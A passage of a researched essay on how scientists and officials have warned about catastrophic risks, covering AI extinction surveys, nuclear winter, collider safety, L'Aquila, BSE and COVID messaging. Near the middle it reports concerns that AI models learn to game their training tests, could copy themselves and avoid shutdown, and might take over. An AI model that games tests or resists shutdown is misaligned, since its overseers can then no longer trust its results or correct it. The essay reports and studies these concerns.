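Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

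The median makes that increase look larger than it was, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range (40% to 60%) to the middle of the next. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

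| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The two studies are compatible because Kestin and Soares measured belief, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people thought would move them to act. Someone can leave a talk convinced that AI will probably destroy humanity and still be more likely to write to a politician about their children's use of chatbots than about extinction. The audiences also differed. The Harvard attendees chose to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

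Neither study is strong enough to settle a campaign's strategy. The message test only ranked the themes, so existential risk could have come last among six effective themes or six ineffective ones. Participants didn't sign or send anything; they predicted what would move them, which people don't always do well. With three messages per theme, the results also depend heavily on wording. For example, one badly received message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health.

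The Harvard survey had no comparison group and took place before and after a single event. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they tended to be unpersuaded people who left early, the results overstate the effect.

Both teams also had a stake in their results. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, and he measured the effect of his own talk. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risks, and Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a communications agency. In their paper, they start from the position that the public should be mobilised and argue for campaigning on everyday harms.

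Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak, though they acknowledge that they have not tested them for AI. The explanations are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The first draws on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world when reminded of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death, and the data supported none. Most of those appeals concerned the reader's own death from something like smoking, so messages about extinction might work differently, but the explanation needs better evidence.

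A campaign about jobs or children would reduce existential risk only if it led to broader rules. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could, because outrage over a chatbot's role in a suicide might produce safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the outrage might instead produce age limits and warning labels. Those measures could fully satisfy parents without doing anything to prevent extinction.

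### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Only 7.5% of the Americans and 3.2% of the British had heard about nuclear winter from recent media or culture.

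Everyone in Ingram's survey read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said how they thought the West should respond. Half had first seen graphics about nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among those who saw the graphics in the United States and 13% lower in the United Kingdom. Fewer than one in five people supported retaliation, so the differences were only about two or three percentage points. With 750 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

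The direction of the effect makes sense, since nuclear winter means that even a successful strike could starve the country that launched it. This kind of warning also avoids the usual problem of efficacy, because people are asked to oppose an action by their own government, which can avoid causing the harm by holding back. It is unclear whether a small change in public opinion would influence a leader with minutes to decide.

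### Admitting uncertainty

Communicators often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. In 2020 the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment ran on the BBC News website.

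People noticed the uncertainty, but giving it as a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. This evidence suggests that an official who estimates that an outbreak will kill between 8,000 and 12,000 people would lose little trust by giving the range, and should prefer it to a vague caution.

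Existential risks involve a different kind of uncertainty. Statisticians can measure unemployment and calculate a margin of error, whereas experts on AI disagree about the probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred or more. Readers given a range from 0.1% to 25% may conclude mainly that nobody knows. Uncertainty can also keep people from acting even when they trust the source. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no reason to distrust the experimenters, but uncertainty about the threshold still ruined cooperation.

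### When experts argue at length

Public audiences usually hear a warning once and briefly. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has tested whether experts move closer to agreement when they have months to examine each other's arguments.

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, at first made up of only experts or only superforecasters and later mixed. They also wrote explanations for other teams to criticise. The institute rewarded good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The table gives the median final estimates. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

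| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. The experts and superforecasters remained furthest apart on AI, where the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. One possible reason was that participants had too many questions to cover and too little incentive to engage deeply with people who disagreed with them.

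The institute therefore organised a more focused debate in 2023, in which 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking with each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This reduced the ratio between the two medians from 250 to just over 160.

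The participants learned why they disagreed. By the end, each side could describe the other's position, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected even that answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

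Much of the dispute was about timing and how the world generally works. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the median probability estimate was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The sceptics expected change to come slowly and thought that extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought the arrival of something more intelligent than humans was reason enough for alarm.

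These groups were small and chosen because their members disagreed, and the members had already thought about the subject. Similarly, in the Harvard audience, the people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. Arguments may mainly persuade people who have not heard them before. If so, public talks can change opinion even when debates among specialists do not.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens low estimates of the risk that depended on slow progress. It does not show whose estimate of extinction was right,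 because accuracy on the short-term questions bore little relation to people's views of the long-term danger.

### Concern and priority in the polls

People can worry about a danger, want the government to regulate it and still consider it less important than almost everything else. Pollsters measure these attitudes with different questions, and the answers are easy to confuse.

Agreement is high on the mildest survey question. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. It is easy to agree with such a statement, and respondents did not have to say what should receive less attention in return.

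People give AI much lower priority when they have to rank it against other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. They conclude that AI has low salience, meaning few people put it near the top of their list, and that lobbyists and officials therefore have more influence over policy than voters do.

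*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, conducted in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary AI regulations that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that favoured innovation. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gap between government and company control or the gap between national and international rules.

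Support for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the preference was not statistically significant. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, but whether they were on the political left or right made no difference. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries with the most powerful AI industries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

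AI may still be a low priority for the public, since Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between AI policies, not between AI and other problems. Their questions covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results do not measure how many people fear extinction. A politician could correctly conclude that voters favour safety but that few will change their vote over it.

The ranking from June 2025 is weak evidence of opinion at the end of 2026, because public attention can change quickly. In data collected by Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, and through the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

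## How scientists have warned of unprecedented global threats

While experiments show how people react in the minutes after they read a warning, history shows how opponents answer the scientists and what governments decide to do over the following years. It is usually easy to tell whether a warning got attention, but much harder to tell whether it changed policy, because governments that change course tend to have several reasons.

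### Asking the experts

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American group that works on epidemics and biological weapons, studied past warnings to improve future ones. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) examines how to persuade people to act against biological risks that could harm the whole human species. In 2017 the researchers interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, mostly by telephone for 45 to 60 minutes, about what counts as such a risk, how to prevent or contain one, and how to talk about it persuasively. In April and May 2018 they interviewed 20 people who had helped raise the alarm about nuclear winter (seven), bioterrorism (seven) and climate change (six).

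The 44 experts disagreed about what they would be warning of. Most thought first of natural pandemics, such as the Black Death or the influenza of 1918. Those who knew more about biotechnology pointed out that humanity had recovered from every natural pandemic so far, and thought an engineered pathogen was more likely to do permanent damage. Several disliked the term "global catastrophic biological risk", which they found alarmist, hard to translate and typical of rich countries' worries. One said people in poorer countries would reply that their children were already dying of malaria and tuberculosis.

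The most common advice was to stress the everyday benefits of preparing, since a health system that copes well with cholera will also cope better with a new virus. One expert objected that preparing for a rainy day in Florida is different from preparing for a hurricane, and that catastrophes would lose out on funding if advocates made them sound routine. Schoch-Spana and colleagues sided with the majority and suggested using "pandemic" as a memorable stand-in for the whole category. The word is easier to grasp, but most people associate it with influenza, whereas the experts who feared permanent damage worried mainly about engineered pathogens.

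### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter grew out of research on dust. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known as TTAPS, had studied dust storms on Mars and other planets. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sun. Paul Crutzen and John Birks then suggested that smoke from fires could darken the sky after a nuclear war. TTAPS modelled the combined effects of smoke and dust on a computer. In many of their simulated wars, which used several thousand megatons of explosives, daylight fell to a few per cent of its normal level and temperatures on land fell to between −15°C and −25°C. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and others added that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mainly from famine.

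Sagan, who was famous for his television series *Cosmos*, told the public about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the full paper. In October 1983 he described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers. TTAPS presented them to other scientists at a conference in Washington at about the same time, but the journal *Science* did not publish the paper until December. By then, many Americans knew of nuclear winter and associated it with Sagan's campaign against nuclear weapons.

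On 20 November, between the magazine article and the paper, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. The film showed blast, burns and radiation sickness rather than a global winter, but Sagan explained the theory in the televised discussion that followed. Because the film and the theory reached the same audience within weeks, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found little change in their views on arms policy.

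In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be milder than first predicted, closer to a "nuclear autumn". They still expected serious consequences, but people who had worked on the theory told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that the dispute made scientists seem less sure of the basic finding than they were. The choice of scenarios also damaged trust. TTAPS used a 5,000-megaton war as their reference case, and Ehrlich's group used 10,000 megatons because they "wished to impress decision-makers". As in the formal models of expert advice, listeners who know that an expert prefers the most alarming figure have a reason to discount it.

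Some officials tried to keep the work quiet. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked for NASA, which threatened to cut their research funding. One scientist recalled that a NASA administrator phoned him the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his results. Another said that the Defense Nuclear Agency withdrew his grant because the research supported the theory. These are the scientists' accounts, without the officials' replies, but they help explain why one interviewee thought speaking out on nuclear policy was career suicide for a junior researcher.

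The theory survived in a modified form. An international review that began publishing in 1985 increased agreement that the danger was real. More recent models by Toon and the meteorologist Alan Robock suggest that even a war between India and Pakistan could cut harvests enough to cause starvation around the world.

The warnings' effect on policy is less clear. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* in October 1983, before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do all it could to maintain a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, so the film did not turn him against existing nuclear weapons policy. In a 1985 newspaper interview he mentioned nuclear winter and compared it with the cold summer that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. According to Schoch-Spana and colleagues, Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan in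 1988 that nuclear winter had influenced his decision to curb the arms race, and he said much the same in a 2000 interview.

Gorbachev's statements are the best evidence that the warnings mattered, but he also had economic reasons to cut military spending, and a statesman may prefer to credit science and conscience instead. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, two years before the TTAPS paper, so the idea of the 1987 treaty did not come from nuclear winter research. That research may have made Gorbachev more willing to accept the idea.

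The theory gave other countries a new reason to care. One interviewee remembered delegates at the United Nations in 1989 being chilled to hear what a war between the superpowers could do to their own countries. But another, who had a medical background, thought the public reacted more strongly to the destruction of Boston or New York than to a distant famine.

### Bioterrorism and climate change

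Warnings about bioterrorism had little effect until an attack took place. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, founded a centre at Johns Hopkins in 1998 to alert doctors and officials to the danger. To make it vivid, he and others who shared his concern ran exercises such as Dark Winter, in which senior officials had to manage a simulated smallpox attack. One of them carried a bottle of harmless white powder into talks with politicians to show how easily anthrax could pass through security.

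Before 11 September 2001, one scientist had trouble getting appointments with senior congressional staff. On 12 September, members of Congress began contacting him. Within weeks, letters containing anthrax had killed five people and infected 17 others. Congress passed laws in 2004 and 2006 to speed up drug and vaccine development and strengthen national preparedness. One interviewee thought the anthrax letters had done more to raise awareness than his own work.

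Henderson's centre had already convened a working group that recommended medical responses to the most likely agents, so officials had advice available when they finally wanted it. The government seems to have acted when it did because of the attack, but the earlier warnings may have influenced its response. Critics of the new policy argued that the money would have saved more lives if the government had spent it on tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases that were already killing large numbers of people.

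The climate scientist James Hansen reported in 1981 that the Earth had warmed by 0.4°C in a century, consistent with the greenhouse effect. Widespread attention came only in June 1988, when he told Congress during an unusually hot summer that the effect was already changing the climate, and newspaper coverage soared. Since his basic message was the same in 1981, the weather seems to explain much of the increase in attention, although the evidence was also stronger by 1988 and Congress was a more prominent platform.

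Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later that year, but news coverage declined as people forgot the heat. Unlike the other warnings, this one threatened a large part of the economy. Conservative American think tanks tried to discredit the case for climate change in 159 of 224 publications between 1990 and 1997. The world now emits far more carbon dioxide each year than it did when Hansen testified.

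### What the interviews can show

Schoch-Spana and colleagues used these interviews to develop advice for people who warn about biological risks. They recommended that these communicators connect the danger to current events, be ready to use a crisis, and appeal to the audience's own interests as well as humanity's. Warnings should offer specific solutions and include moderate scenarios as well as the worst case. Scientists should not wait for complete consensus before speaking, but a broad group from several disciplines should examine the evidence first. Those who speak in public should also be open about their values and conflicts of interest.

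The interviews are good evidence of what happened out of public view and of the obstacles scientists thought they faced, but they cannot show which tactics worked. Schoch-Spana and colleagues chose three warnings that had become well known and did not compare them with warnings that everyone ignored. Most interviewees had issued the warnings themselves, so they were judging the effect of their own efforts, 35 years later in the case of nuclear winter. The researchers were also studying the founder of their own institution, since Henderson's centre later became the Center for Health Security.

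The experiments on fear appeals provide stronger evidence for offering a solution than for avoiding extreme scenarios. The nuclear winter case suggests more narrowly that a worst-case scenario can attract an audience's attention but damage the scientists' credibility with their colleagues.

### How small a risk is small enough?

In 1999, physicists tried to reassure a public frightened by the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which was about to smash gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces the scare to the letters page of *Scientific American*, where a reader asked whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles of "strange matter".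 He likened the feared outcome, in which a strangelet converts everything it touches into strange matter, to the runaway ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. He called this disaster "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking about it.

Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that a catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, the collider to produce such a lump, and the lump to have a negative charge. They thought each condition unlikely and considered the theoretical case against a catastrophe strong enough on its own.

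They also offered evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays have struck its surface for billions of years, causing collisions somewhat like those at RHIC, and have not turned it into strange matter. But under the panel's most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival could show only that the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 10,000. The first version of the report described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

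The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of RHIC's safety than it sounds. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, then on those assumptions about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon by now, and its survival would be practically impossible. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, only one dangerous strangelet should have formed there on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a large risk much better than a small one. It would rule out nothing if only collisions between gold nuclei were dangerous, because most of the relevant collisions on the Moon involve lighter nuclei such as iron.

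A second team, linked to the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million over ten years. They wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but that limit would still allow a high chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the six billion people then alive. A risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that these figures were upper limits and that the real risk might well be zero.

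Kent then derived a limit from existing safety policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the limit for killing six billion people would be about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowered the limit to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

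Some scientists and officials preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid impact, which Kent put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He replied that one unavoidable danger does not justify adding another. A better objection to his standard is that it ignores the benefits of research, though he noted that a laboratory relying on those benefits would have to stop calling the risk negligible. His limits are extremely strict, but they can sometimes be met. Jaffe and colleagues cited a calculation that put the risk of a different disaster, in which a collision would destabilise empty space itself, below 2 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

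Few scientists have said what chance of catastrophe they would accept. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects several examples. The table shows the expected deaths at each of these levels of risk, counting only people alive at the time.

| Danger | Chance accepted | By whom | Expected deaths |
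|---|---|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million | Arthur Compton, physicist | 7,000 |
| Strangelets at RHIC | 2 in 100 million over ten years | The CERN team | 120 |
| Strangelets at RHIC | Well below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year | Kent | Far below one |
| Advanced AI | 2% | Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 160 million |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Compton's comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. His colleague Hans Bethe insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Aaronson said his limit "might be as high as" 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. Even so, the range shows how much can depend on which scientist is asked.

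In response to Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel refined its calculation, lowered the weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, the government had authorised the collider, partly on the basis of the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old text. According to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), press interest had died down soon after the first reassurances. RHIC started up in 2000 and ran for longer than planned, with more collisions and other kinds of nuclei. As of 2016, Johnson had found no new safety assessment.

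Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to study its dangers well in advance, using limits that society had already agreed on. The Brookhaven panel did not meet that standard, since its members hoped to take part in the research or use its results. Later events also supported his call for caution about confident assurances. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that CERN's next machine could make one under certain assumptions. CERN commissioned further reviews, and the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again found no danger.

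Very small risk estimates can also leave out ordinary mistakes. When NASA sent the plutonium-powered Cassini probe past Earth in 1999, it estimated the chance of an accident caused by software errors at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely. Weeks later, as Johnson points out, NASA lost a Mars probe because some of its software used imperial units instead of metric.

### Warnings from AI scientists

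AI researchers have no natural precedent from which to judge the risk, and no agreed way of calculating it. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a danger would be, the more seriously people should take it, even if it is unlikely. He criticises *Nature* for dismissing warnings of extinction without strong enough evidence. His main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers had claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

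Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers had designed the part that failed and were warning about the next day's launch, whereas leading AI scientists disagreed about systems that did not yet exist. His principle covers when people may ignore a warning, but not what they should do about one they accept. For AI, he suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. By Kent's method, even that risk would mean 800 expected deaths.

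In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In May, Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it, but governments had no specific request to accept or refuse.

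The sentence got more attention from politicians than from the public. Online searches for "AI regulation" barely changed, but in October 2023 President Biden issued an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The scientists' warnings probably contributed to Biden's order, although ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The pause that the letter called for never happened. AI Impacts noted that Google released its most capable model yet in December 2023, and today's systems are far more powerful than the ones the letter wanted to delay.

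Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, gave a more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the tests. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

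AI Impacts had earlier reported Christiano's estimate of the total risk of extinction from AI as 10–20%. That estimate is hard to compare with his warning of a high risk of takeover within three years, because a takeover might not kill everyone and he did not say how high the risk was. His warning gives a date, which most warnings of extinction do not. But three years without a takeover would not prove him wrong, because he did not say one was certain, and governments or companies may act on warnings like his in the meantime.

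## Communication failures in disasters, epidemics and nuclear crises

Lesser emergencies are better documented than unprecedented dangers. When people die, courts and inquiries can force officials to hand over records of meetings and phone calls, which show who knew what and whom they told.

### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in October 2008, and more than 100 struck in March 2009 alone. Cracks appeared in buildings. An amateur seismologist added to the anxiety by predicting a large earthquake from radon emissions, a method that seismologists do not accept. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses more than 1,100 pages of court papers to reconstruct what happened next.

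On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Department of Civil Protection, phoned the regional councillor Daniela Stati and told her that her staff must never say such things about earthquakes. He said he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", to calm people down. The experts would say, he told her, that a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so the big one would never come.

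That argument is wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about as much energy as 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4, so a hundred of the smaller ones would release less than 4% of that energy. A burst of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely, although an international commission that advised the Italian government after the disaster found that the chance typically stays below 1% a day.

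The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, said that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. Nobody discussed which buildings were weak or what residents should do in the meantime. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

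Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had already told a local television station that there was no danger, that scientists considered the steady discharge of energy favourable, and that people would do better to drink a glass of local wine than to worry. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting. The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain* places his remarks after the meeting, but the court papers put the interview earlier that day. If the court papers are right, he was reporting a scientific opinion that the experts had not yet given.

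At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a judge sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter and other offences. He ruled that they had shared a duty to assess the whole risk, including weak buildings, and to correct misleading statements. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014, finding that they had given sound advice and that only the Department was responsible for informing the public. The court cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

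Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a political stunt. Bertolaso's phone call is strong evidence of what he wanted, and two of the scientists phoned him that night to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". The evidence of what the experts said is weaker, because nobody recorded the meeting and the formal minutes date from the day of the earthquake, when everyone knew how their words would look. However, one participant told Imperiale and Vanclay that the minutes were accurate. Courts have also disagreed about how much the reassurance mattered. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* describes a later civil case in which judges held that the state was not liable for the deaths of seven students.

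### British beef

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. A working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Later that year the government banned the use of cattle brains, spinal cords and other risky tissue in human food. Officials went on to cite Southwood's conclusion as settled science and largely forgot his warning.

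In May 1990 a cat died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might spread to other species in a way that scrapie, its equivalent in sheep, did not. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, assured the public that beef was safe. Lord Phillips, the judge who led the later public inquiry, found that Acheson had avoided the question of whether BSE could spread to other species. Acheson considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infective. Phillips noted, in a passage that The Telegraph reprinted, that Acheson did not tell the public this.

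Besides shoppers, the omission affected slaughterhouse workers and inspectors. Those who had heard that beef was safe had little reason to think that a scrap of spinal cord left on a carcass could kill someone. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, pointed out that Phillips had found significant failures in enforcing the safety measures. Brown also said that ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health. He was criticising a rival party's government, but the inquiry's findings supported his main charge.

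On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, had killed 80 people by the time Phillips reported in October 2000, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. The British total later reached 178. Many victims had probably eaten infected material before the 1989 ban, so franker statements in 1990 would have come too late for them.

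Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, in The Irish Times, reported his finding that the government had been "preoccupied" with preventing alarm. He called its campaign of reassurance a mistake. People felt betrayed when the announcement came in 1996. Officials would have had much less to retract if they had said that beef was probably safe and explained what they were removing as a precaution.

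### Airborne spread and masks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities gave firm answers to two questions that scientists had not settled. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) said on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so it advised people to wash their hands and keep their distance.

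Within days, a group of aerosol scientists told WHO officials that people could also catch the virus by breathing in much smaller particles that hang in the air. In their own account of the dispute, *COVID 19 and Airborne Transmission* (2023), they write that the WHO dismissed their concerns. One early sign of airborne spread was a choir practice in Washington State that March, where 52 of the 60 people who sang with one infected person became confirmed or probable cases.

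The journalist Dyani Lewis interviewed dozens of specialists for Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022). She found that the WHO had discounted investigations of outbreaks like this one because they were not definitive proof, although such proof is hard to get quickly during an epidemic. The WHO had no definitive proof for its own statement either. It acknowledged in July 2020 that airborne spread was possible in some settings, but did not call the virus airborne without qualification until December 2021.

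Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the mistake to the early twentieth century, when public health reformers were fighting the old belief that bad air caused disease. Doctors came to treat infection at close range as a sign that droplets spread the disease, even though small particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Several of these researchers were involved in the dispute, but Lewis's interviews support their view that the WHO relied on poor assumptions.

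Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US advice on masks changed within five weeks. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for ordinary people, but added that health workers needed them. Many people found it hard to believe both statements. On 3 April, US officials recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. They had a good reason, since it was becoming clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus. But the first message had been so firm that the change looked like an admission that officials had misled people to protect hospital supplies. Officials could have said from the start that masks were scarce, that hospitals needed them most, and that nobody yet knew how much they would help everyone else.

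The consequences of these messages are hard to measure because no country tried both. People spent money and effort on disinfecting surfaces when they might have improved ventilation instead, but nobody can say how many infections the delay caused.

### The Hawaii missile alert

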